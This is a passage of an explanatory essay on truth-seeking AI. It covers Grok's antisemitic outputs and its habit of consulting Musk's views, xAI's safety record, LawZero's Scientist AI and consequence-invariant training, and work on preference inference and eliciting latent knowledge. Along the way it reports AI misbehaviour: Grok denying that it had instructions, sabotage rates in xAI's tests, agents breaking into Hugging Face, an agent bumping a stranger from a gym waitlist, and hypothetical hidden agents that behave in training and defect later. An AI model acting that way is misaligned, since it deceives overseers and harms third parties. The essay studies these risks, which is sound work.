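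xAI apologised and said that it had intended Grok to give helpful and truthful answers. Its statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, blamed an update to code outside the language model that had been active for 16 hours. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* gives more of the explanation. The update made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones, and gave it unintended instructions, one of which was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". None of this establishes how much the deliberate change of instructions contributed.

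The news agency AFP found that Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, sometimes referred to Musk's views before answering, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. In an answer about New York's mayoral election, Grok 4 warned that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". It didn't mention Musk in most of its answers, and when AFP asked, it denied having instructions to consult him.

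These failures are weak evidence about whether an AI that wanted only to understand the universe would be safe, because that was never Grok's only goal. An AI with only that goal wouldn't copy X users' praise of Hitler or check its answers against its owner's opinions. For the same reason, Grok's ordinary good behaviour doesn't support Musk's theory.

The failures are much better evidence that truth-seeking is hard to build into a model. xAI had made truth-seeking its mission and controlled both Grok's training and its instructions, yet a few lines of text and some users' posts were enough to change what Grok presented as true. Musk wants Grok to say things that are "correct, not politically correct", but being willing to offend doesn't make a model accurate, and Grok produced offensive falsehoods. A more careful developer might have avoided these mistakes, so they don't show that the task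 is impossible.

Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required the language models that US agencies buy to be truth-seeking. The order concerns whether a model's answers are truthful and objective, so a model could comply regardless of its goal.

### Safety work in 2026

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The following month it published a risk framework, under which it could release a model that lied on fewer than half of the MASK questions. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. It also noted that xAI went on to release a coding model with a rate of 71.9%.

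In early 2026, former employees told The Verge that xAI no longer had a functioning safety team. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that a separate safety department would be powerless and serve to reassure outsiders. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, agrees that safety should be everyone's job but thinks a company still needs safety specialists. In June, a former engineer sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

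xAI has not stopped testing its models. It gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to check for deception and scheming, and its own audit found less sabotage than in earlier models. In scenarios designed to provoke sabotage, Grok 4.20 acted against the user 14% of the time and against xAI 4% of the time, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. The card for Grok 4.6, published four months later, contains no such audit and no test of political bias.

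Grok 4.7 followed in September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the company claimed record results on two tests of its new safeguards, one for blocking malicious biology research and one for blocking requests for hacking help. These safeguards limit what people can do with Grok, but Musk's argument depends on what an AI would do once people could no longer control it.

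## LawZero's Scientist AI

Musk hopes that an AI with the goal of understanding the universe would choose to keep people alive. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants by contrast to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals. He launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to do this, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is asleep under the tree. A simulator of the laws of physics could predict where the apple will land without preferring that it land anywhere in particular. LawZero wants its system to predict people, companies and other AIs with the same lack of preference.

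Bengio and colleagues published the first full proposal in February 2025. It divides agency into three parts: affordances (the actions open to a system), intelligence (its ability to learn and reason), and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal). A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no such preference if its training weights both kinds of mistake equally, but it has one if its designers give cats double weight. Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs all three to escape human control. They want Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, but they limit its affordances to outputting probabilities and try to leave out goal-directedness altogether.

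Scientist AI's training objective is to match the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, so no future event can raise the model's score. But the data consist mostly of things people wrote, which may be false, and a network trained on a harmless objective may still end up with a goal.

### One claim's path through the system

Suppose a company announces that its weedkiller is harmless to people. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim roughly as often as its training texts do.

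LawZero would first rewrite the announcement as a record of who said what, a step called contextualization. The resulting sentence, "Company X stated on 3 May that its weedkiller is harmless," is true even if the company is lying. Lu and Bengio (2026) give a similar example in *AI Safety*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results enter the dataset as plain facts. Everything else enters as a "communication act", labelled with its source, place and date. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers in this category.

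Whether the weedkiller really is harmless becomes a latent variable, something the data don't state but that may help explain them. The main component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that the product is harmless. As an invented example, suppose this probability starts at 50%, and the company would call the product harmless 95% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't. The announcement then raises the probability only to 54%. Suppose the dataset also contains measurements from an independent trial that found no harm, a result with a 90% chance if the product is harmless and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability then rises to 84%.

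A thousand copies of the announcement would add very little evidence, because one company's wish to sell weedkiller explains all of them. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Scientist AI would learn more about the people who write such things, but would not necessarily change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

Another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. For example, the Explainer might propose that the company's own tests found no harm. If the Predictor gives this statement a 70% chance, and estimates that the product is 95% likely to be harmless if the statement is true and 59% likely if it is false, the weighted average is again 84%. If the Predictor's direct answer were 95%, it would conflict with this average, and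 training penalises such inconsistencies.

The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to the separation of powers in a state, where the police bring charges and a court judges them independently. But whenever a text makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. Without this rule, the Predictor would get little training in judging plain facts outside science and mathematics, because almost all the data in other areas consists of things people said.

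Finally, ordinary computer code, called the scaffold, determines whether to release the answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a listed harm if the user sees the answer, and the probability otherwise. If releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor, the user sees only the word "noprediction". A gardener asking about the weedkiller would probably get the 84%. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

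Because the rule compares odds, it is much stricter about small risks than large ones. If the odds may at most double, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised a risk from 0.1% to 1%, which increases the odds about tenfold. It would release one that raised a risk from 50% to 60%, which increases the odds by half. A designer who cared about the number of people harmed might also want to limit the absolute increase in risk.

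Contextualization also helps with the risk that a language model will write what a hostile AI would write. Scientist AI would treat a hostile AI's plan as something an AI wrote, and users would ask whether the plan would work. The risk returns if users ask what a skilled agent would do next. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore prevent public users from asking how agents would behave, for example how an expert chemist would make LSD.

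### What consequence-invariant training forbids and allows

A Predictor that gives accurate answers might still have learned to steer events. LawZero's main safeguard against this is consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues define in their 2026 paper. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences have already happened or developers only predict or want them. This rule covers the training objective, the way each training step changes the network, and the choice between saved versions of the network, called checkpoints.

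Developers therefore can't reward a Predictor for forecasts that turn out well after people have acted on them, or deploy five checkpoints and keep the one with the smallest errors. This kind of selection led Krueger and colleagues' programs to make their own tasks easier. Bengio warned in his talk that a system trained to reduce its future errors, even in simulation, would have an incentive to bias its forecasts so that engineers gave it more computing power.

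The rule does allow developers to train the Predictor to forecast the consequences of actions, including the release of its own answers. They score each forecast by how closely it matches the posterior, whether the consequence is good or bad. They may also add events from after deployment to a later Predictor's dataset. If a newspaper's forecast had caused a bank run, the new data would include both, so the next Predictor could learn that the forecast caused the run. The guardrail may also consider consequences, because people can inspect the code that defines its criteria.

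The rule would be harder to enforce across companies. If several firms sold Predictors and customers abandoned the ones whose forecasts came out badly, the market would select Predictors by their results in deployment, even if each firm followed the rule.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. A shuffle, σ, rearranges the possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. Applying it to a Predictor Q means relabelling Q's questions and answers in the same way, which gives a new Predictor, σQ. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

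ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν is the probability that a training step turns one Predictor into another. The objective must also give Q and σQ the same score.

Suppose two election candidates, Red and Blue, are identical in every respect that the data record. Swapping their names throughout would not affect a training method that scores the Predictor only on how well it explains the past. A method that favours Predictors whose published forecasts help Red win would be affected, so it fails the test.

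Another example in the paper shows what a Predictor can't do if it has this symmetry itself. A marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast influences the direction. To bring the marker to +5 from anywhere, the Predictor would have to push right at both −3 and +3. But left-right symmetry means that if it pushes right at −3, it must push left equally hard at +3. The Predictor could still steer the marker to zero, because doing so treats left and right alike.

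This protection depends on how many genuine symmetries the future has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. Real candidates differ in many ways, so a shuffle usually can't swap them. The definition also applies to training, not to every Predictor that training produces, because a partly trained network makes asymmetric mistakes. Bengio and colleagues say the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that they haven't yet worked out exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the rule in words.

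### Predictions that affect their own truth

In the earlier bank-run example, a newspaper's forecast is accurate if it publishes 10%, 60% or 90%. LawZero would instead have the Predictor answer questions like "If the newspaper published 30%, how likely would a run be?" This has only one right answer, about 25%. The Predictor can answer the same question for any number, but it doesn't choose which number the newspaper publishes.

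The scaffold makes that choice. It looks for a number that would still be the Predictor's forecast after people had read it. If there are several, it chooses between them by explicit criteria, such as which carries the lowest risk of a listed harm. In this case it would publish 10%. If none exists, it publishes a number that comes as close as possible. In the earlier example of infections and social distancing, where officials' response changes abruptly at 50%, even the closest number would be wrong by 50 percentage points.

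Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing a forecast without regard to its consequences, for instance by publishing the most uncertain one. For the bank, that would be 60%, the forecast closest to even odds, which would make a run six times as likely as publishing 10% would. The newer rule avoids this result only because someone has specified for the scaffold that bank runs are bad.

The 2025 proposal relied more on questions about a world in which the answer has no influence, as with a counterfactual oracle. Bengio and colleagues noticed that if the imagined world contradicts the data, training can't penalize any answer. The answer is a conditional probability, which is one probability divided by another, and in this case both are zero. A hidden agent in the network could then give whichever answer served its goals. To prevent this, they propose that the guardrail reject questions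 with impossible or extremely improbable premises.

Questions about what would happen after each possible forecast are hard to answer because the newspaper publishes only one, so there is no data on how readers would have reacted to the others. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers is still an open problem. The 2026 paper suggests creating small artificial cases in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. The Predictor would then learn that forecasts can have effects, but depositors may react quite differently from the participants in an artificial case.

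### The safety bound

Training starts with a random network and passes through many imperfect Predictors on its way towards the posterior. The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the chance that one of these is dangerous. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. For example, the harm might be the system copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring.

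Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. They then prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, measured over the random networks that training starts from. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band.

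To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that at any given loss, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

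By the definitions of C_bad and R_shell, the share of dangerous Predictors within each band can't exceed C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that product either. It is harder to determine whether the product is small, and nobody has calculated either factor for a real system.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to gradually damage 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ Predictors would make all of them. In his talk, Bengio compared this to winning a game of Go with random moves. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good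 moves, the chance of winning is 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

But mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that didn't recognise emotional dependence as a harm might misjudge all 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in a million had this flaw, R_shell would be at least one in a million, and a thousandfold increase would raise the bound to one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The argument is therefore much stronger for harms that need a series of unrelated mistakes than for harms that one misunderstanding could cause.

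C_bad matters because training is very good at finding rare things. Go programs learned to win despite odds like those in Bengio's example because training used the result of each game to select which strategies to keep. LawZero argues that consequence-invariant training provides no such signal about harm. Training would then make dangerous Predictors more common only if they happened to share a feature that it favours.

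The ability to forecast what a clever strategist would do may be such a feature. Training would favour this skill in all Predictors because good prediction requires it, and a dangerous Predictor might also need it to coordinate its mistakes. This makes an accidental link between accuracy and danger easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that C_bad is large, because most Predictors with the skill may be honest.

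Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their assumptions. Researchers could train many networks from different random starts, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but a search that found none would prove little, because no one can train enough networks to detect a dangerous one that occurs once in a billion.

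Even a perfect Predictor would be safe only if the guardrail worked over a long series of answers. If the scaffold lets each answer raise the odds of a disaster by up to 1%, and these increases compound, a one-in-a-million risk could grow to about 2% after 1,000 answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers must check this separately for each harm and each use.

The table shows what they prove and what they argue for less formally.

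| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact Bayesian posterior treats equivalent futures alike | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| With enough training, unjustified confidence becomes rare | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every loss | Argued |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Argued |
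| The Predictor understands plain statements as people do | Assumed, with informal support |
| The guardrail is adequate when the Predictor is perfect | Assumed, to be checked case by case |

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Hudson saw no way to select for forecasters that have no goals, because agents that imitate good behaviour would pass the same tests. LawZero answers that such agents are rare and that nothing in its training favours them. Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden agent would have to make coordinated errors to do serious harm, and that training penalises those errors. They also expect the agent's goals to show up in the Explainer's statements.

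This reply is least convincing for an agent that waits, answering honestly in training and making errors only on questions it recognises as real. The design makes this harder by requiring training to include safety questions like those used in the guardrail. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't remember a plan from one to the next. But a question about this week's news can be recognised as later than the training data, and a network could have a fixed policy for such questions without remembering anything.

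A goal could also come from the posterior itself, if one of the theories that explain the data describes an agent with its own agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2025 proposal that longer theories start with lower probabilities. Ten extra bits of instructions for an agent would make a theory 1,024 times less probable. This penalty works if the agent is an addition to an already complete theory. But a short theory can give rise to agents without describing them, as the laws of physics do, so the penalty may not apply. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

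Even a Predictor without goals might encode information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio doesn't claim to have solved it. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident answers will be right, although it may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. A cautious operator could then treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

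Most questions about harm don't have certain answers, so Bengio replaces them with questions about probability, which do, given a prior and data. For example, nobody can know for certain whether a new drug will injure someone next year, but the statement "the posterior probability of an injury is between 2% and 3%" is either true or false. The Predictor can in principle work out which, and the guardrail can use the answer.

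When asked at the same talk which part of the plan was most likely to prove difficult, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift, and that he couldn't completely rule this out. The network might come to use "the weedkiller is harmless" to mean something like "officials would call the weedkiller harmless". The two would usually agree, but a guardrail would go wrong in exactly the cases where they didn't. LawZero counters that the sentence has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, which leaves little room for a different meaning. The 2026 paper recommends testing this, for example by comparing the Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "someone said X".

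### Limited computing power and missing evidence

No computer can calculate the exact posterior over everything that people can put into words, so LawZero proposes a safety margin. If the guardrail allows a 1% risk and the Predictor's estimates may be wrong by up to 0.4 percentage points, the scaffold should release only answers with an estimated risk below 0.6%. More computing power would reduce the error and allow a smaller margin.

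A margin works only if developers know roughly how large the errors are. The 2025 proposal compares the search for good theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can measure the height of any spot she visits, but she can't be sure she hasn't missed a whole range. If developers gave the system every theory that scientists have proposed, it would consider those but could still miss one that nobody has thought of, and its estimate of its own error wouldn't reveal that a theory was missing.

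An honest Predictor can also miss a hazard because it lacks evidence. With only the evidence available in 1930, it would have assigned a low probability to refrigerator gases damaging the ozone layer. It would still count as safe under LawZero's theorem, which defines danger by the posterior rather than by what happens. Bengio and colleagues say they don't settle whether the data contain enough information about the relevant hazards.

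Evidence can also be deliberately false. An audience member at Bengio's talk suggested that an attacker could exploit the process that separates claims from facts. Attributing claims to their sources offers some protection, since a false article is then treated only as evidence that somebody published it. Attribution wouldn't help if the attacker tricked the sorting program into entering a false claim in the dataset as a measurement.

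Observation alone often can't establish causes. If people who take a vitamin live longer, the vitamin may be helping them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Predictor would average over the theories that fit the data. Unlike a knowledge-seeking agent, it has no incentive to run the experiment that would decide between them. This makes it safer, but less useful for science unless somebody else runs the experiments.

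The 2025 proposal adds an experiment generator that favours experiments with a high expected information gain. The guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, and people would carry out the rest. This brings back part of the problem with the knowledge-seeking agent, because the generator's training rewards the same quantity that the agent pursues and gives no weight to the people whom an experiment might harm. Preventing such harm therefore depends on the guardrail and the human researchers. Bengio and colleagues also want to stop the generator from proposing experiments that would tamper with the source of the information.

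### Competing with agents and becoming one

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is plausible within the design, because errors that would let a harmful plan through also increase the training loss. But Scientist AI might still not match its rivals, because consequence-invariant training prevents it from learning from the results of its own actions, which is how developers train many of today's most capable agents. The 2026 paper argues that a good Predictor could in principle recover everything a language model knows about the next word, but doesn't test this.

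Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, was sceptical because he thought the large AI companies would be investing in the design if it were more capable. Bengio answered that the companies didn't really understand his work, since he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. His explanation is reasonable for 2025, but less so now that the paper is public.

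Time and money are harder problems. A version of Scientist AI that could compete with the best models would cost billions of dollars to train, and Bengio hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government help. Frontier models may become dangerous before he can finish. He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance that everyone dies justifies trying, and that he saw no better path. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it is little evidence that the research will succeed in time.

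LawZero's cheaper short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to estimate and explain the risks of another AI's actions. The full version would start from a randomly initialized network, because a pretrained model may already have learned to imitate human goals. The short-term guardrail would therefore lack much of the protection the theorem describes, but it could still be better than the monitors companies use now.

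Customers want agents, and Bengio now thinks he can build one on the Predictor. In the design he described to Wiblin, a program uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then chooses what to do based on those estimates. He said the same kind of mathematics could show that such an agent is safe. The paper published that July doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor, and LawZero describes them as current research.

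An agent searches for actions that score well, and some will score well only because the Predictor is wrong about them. If an agent considered a million harmful plans and the Predictor mistakenly approved one in 100,000, about ten would pass. A person who thought of a single harmful plan would almost certainly be stopped, but an agent that searched through all million would find the ten. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to tool AI, that the danger came from the search over possible outputs. LawZero plans to make the guardrail at least as capable as the agent it checks and to use cautious thresholds. This would reduce mistakes, but a more powerful agent could also search more plans.

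### The Predictor as one guardrail among several

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Bengio and the software researcher Qinghua Lu described a more modest role for the Predictor. They would combine it with ordinary limits on what an agent can access, independent checks, and monitoring the agent can't detect. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would estimate how likely the patch was to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service, or create a new weakness. Software outside the agent would then allow the installation, block it, or refer it to a person.

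They also discuss a much smaller incident, in which an Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, and removed the person at the front of the list. The man asked the agent to undo this, but it couldn't.

A Predictor could easily have forecast that the action would make somebody else lose her place. Whether the guardrail would have stopped the action depends on whether anyone had listed that loss as a harm. LawZero acknowledges this limitation, saying that its training produces neither a flatterer nor a schemer, but not a saint either. The Predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle, but it has no preference about whether people follow it. Someone still has to choose the principles and decide how much risk to accept.

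The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how well the Predictor works or how often training would produce a dangerous one. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues had said they were working on the system and testing each component as they went. Bengio told Wiblin in April that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering and more computing power.

One of the paper's suggested experiments wouldn't require a frontier-scale budget. Researchers could train an existing language model further on contextualized data with the new objective, then compare its honesty and reasoning with the original's. A good result would show that separating claims from facts works in practice. It would provide much weaker evidence about hidden goals, because the model would have started out by imitating people, which LawZero's full design is meant to avoid.

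## Whether accuracy includes learning what people want

LawZero's guardrail blocks only harms that somebody has listed. One argument is that a sufficiently accurate AI wouldn't need the list. To predict the world well, an AI has to predict people, whose actions depend largely on what they want. It also has to work out what people mean in order to answer their questions well. Someone who asks for the quickest way to get her mother out of a burning building wants her mother to survive, and a system that suggested sending her out of a tenth-floor window would have misunderstood the question. On this view, nobody has to add human values to an epistemic objective, because any system that achieves the objective will have learned them.

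This argument treats three conclusions as one: that an accurate AI would know what people want, that it would report this truthfully, and that it would act on it. Each could be true without the next. In Yudkowsky's story about the easiest way to get rid of a disease, the machine had to understand the patient very well to predict that he would kill himself. It presumably knew that he wanted to live, and it used its knowledge of him to cause his death.

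### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Suppose a woman comes to two doors every day and always takes the left one. She may want what is behind the left door and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want what is behind the right door and choose wrongly every time. Both explanations predict that she will go left tomorrow, so watching her for longer won't show which explanation is true. Moving what is behind the doors won't either. If there is cake behind the left door, and she follows it when someone moves it to the right, she could want cake and be good at getting it, or want to avoid cake and fail every time.

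Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all her skills and biases and turns R into her behaviour, π = p(R). They assume that an AI has learned π perfectly, so it can predict everything she will do. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

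The table applies this to the doors.

| Value of left | Value of right | How she chooses | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Left |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Left |
| 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever she wants | Left |

An AI rewarded only for accuracy scores the same whichever of the table's three hypotheses it believes, because all three lead to the same forecast. Even a knowledge-seeking agent would therefore have no reason to investigate which one is true.

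The difference matters as soon as the AI acts for her. If it always opens the left door and she wanted the right one, it fails her every day. If it tosses a coin, it fails her half the time whatever she wants, and no other policy guarantees better. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to give a general version of this result, which is that whatever the AI does, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the AI lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

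### Simplicity, brains and shared assumptions

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. By that measure, the reversed theory, in which the woman is wrong every time, is almost exactly as simple as the original, though it sounds more contrived. It needs only two extra minus signs.

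Some absurd theories may be simpler than the sensible one. The theory in the last row of the table copies the woman's behaviour and adds that she wants nothing. A sensible theory needs a lot of detail to separate her wants from her mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's preferences would have to include the size of every such bias. Suppose the copying theory adds 100 bits to a description of someone's behaviour and the sensible theory adds 10,000. A prior that halves a theory's probability with each extra bit would then make the copying theory 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times more probable.

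The result about minus signs is proved for programming languages that can express simple operations briefly, but the claim that sensible theories are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour despite a very long search.

A defender of simplicity could reply that an AI can also use evidence from inside the woman's brain, which the theorem doesn't cover. Asking her what she wants doesn't help, because speaking is also behaviour, and a perfectly incompetent person would say the opposite of what she meant. But if scans showed that one circuit responded to cake, and that she always took whichever option made it most active, many of the stranger planners would become much less plausible. Someone would still have to decide whether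 activity in that circuit was desire or dread. Appealing to evolution doesn't easily settle this, because natural selection works on what animals do, and human goals differ from anything one could call evolution's goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Even a weak assumption can help a lot. For example, assuming that people get what they want more often than not rules out the second row of the table. But stronger assumptions can mislead. Economists often assume that people prefer whatever they choose, which implies that someone who tries and fails to quit smoking every January prefers to smoke.

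All this only partly weakens the claim about knowledge. An AI that predicts people accurately also predicts how they talk about one another, so it will know that nearly everyone would say the woman wants to go left. It learns people's shared assumptions as facts about people. For most everyday purposes, this is as good as knowing what she wants, but it is less useful when people disagree about what somebody wants or would all be wrong.

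### The diamond in the vault

An AI might know something and still not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the vault mentioned earlier, where an AI guards the diamond by operating sensors and machinery. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so one that seems to protect the diamond might replace it with a fake. The predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations, because otherwise it couldn't work out what the camera would show.

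The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the right answers, and hope that it also answered truthfully in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into words. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator turns this into "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
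- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

They agree whenever people can tell what happened. When people can't, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe if it looks safe. Real training data might even favour the simulator, because it would also predict people's labelling mistakes. A forecaster can gain in a similar way by predicting mistakes in the records.

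The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* lists among the honourable mentions the idea of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. Two worlds might look identical on camera even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so a reporter that gives different answers must be using something besides the video. But it might be using some irrelevant detail that differs between the two worlds. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which is to look for predictions that a model reaches in an unusual way.

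The diamond is an easy case, because everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be in a vault. Suppose people ask whether a patient would want an operation if she fully understood the risks. The human simulator would give the answer its trainers would give. A direct translator would have to find a fact about her wishes in the predictor's calculations, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that even a perfect predictor of her behaviour needn't contain one. The question would also be hard for a guardrail built on LawZero's Predictor, although Bengio and colleagues design the Predictor to estimate what is true rather than what people would say.

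### Knowing and caring

An AI might know what people wanted, and tell them so, but still do something else. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this with a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. A superintelligent genie would understand a wish better than the person who made it, but understanding the wish wouldn't change the genie's existing goal.

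Programmers have to write that goal at the start, when neither they nor the AI understands human values well. They might try telling the young AI to adopt better goals once it is clever enough to identify them. Barnett (2023), in *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes Bensinger's answer that this instruction is also code, so the programmers would have to define "better" by their own imperfect criteria. Barnett also quotes a comparison with contraception from a 2017 MIRI research agenda. People who learn that sex evolved for reproduction don't conclude that they should stop using contraceptives. Similarly, an AI that pursued long-run accuracy might learn that its designers would hate it to wreck a power station. It would treat this as another true belief, useful mainly for predicting what the designers would do next.

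*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses an AI whose goal is to make people happy and so plans to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Richard Loosemore argues that such an AI would be incoherent. An AI clever enough to do this would know that its reasoning was fallible, because its abstract concepts would have vague boundaries, its probabilities would contain errors, and it would have to cut its searches short. If its programmers tell it that the plan results from just such an error and it goes ahead anyway, it is treating its conclusion as infallible while knowing that it isn't. Loosemore predicts that the AI would notice this contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a forum version of the paper, is slightly more cautious and predicts that the AI would become less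 unstable and probably safer.

A forum reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, argues that the AI would understand the protests and update its beliefs, accepting that its programmers now saw the goal as a mistake. It would still pursue the goal because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers wanted.

Which side is right depends on whether the goal is open to interpretation. If the AI's goal is happiness in the ordinary sense, the programmers' protest is evidence about what "happiness" means, and an AI that ignored it would be reasoning badly, as Loosemore says. But if the goal is to increase a particular measurement, the protest provides no evidence about how to do that. An accuracy score is such a measurement. The quadratic rule, for example, is a complete formula, so no protest could show that the AI had misread it. Loosemore's argument is therefore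 weakest for AIs with purely epistemic objectives.

He was closer to the truth about how people would build AI. He objected that his opponents always imagined a logical machine with an explicit goal statement, though nobody had ever made a generally intelligent machine of that kind. There were, however, seven billion human brains, and he thought that many weak influences together settle each decision a brain makes. Language models are neural networks, which in this respect resemble brains more than logical machines. They also take a lot of context into account, but this doesn't establish that they will act on what people want.

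### What language models changed

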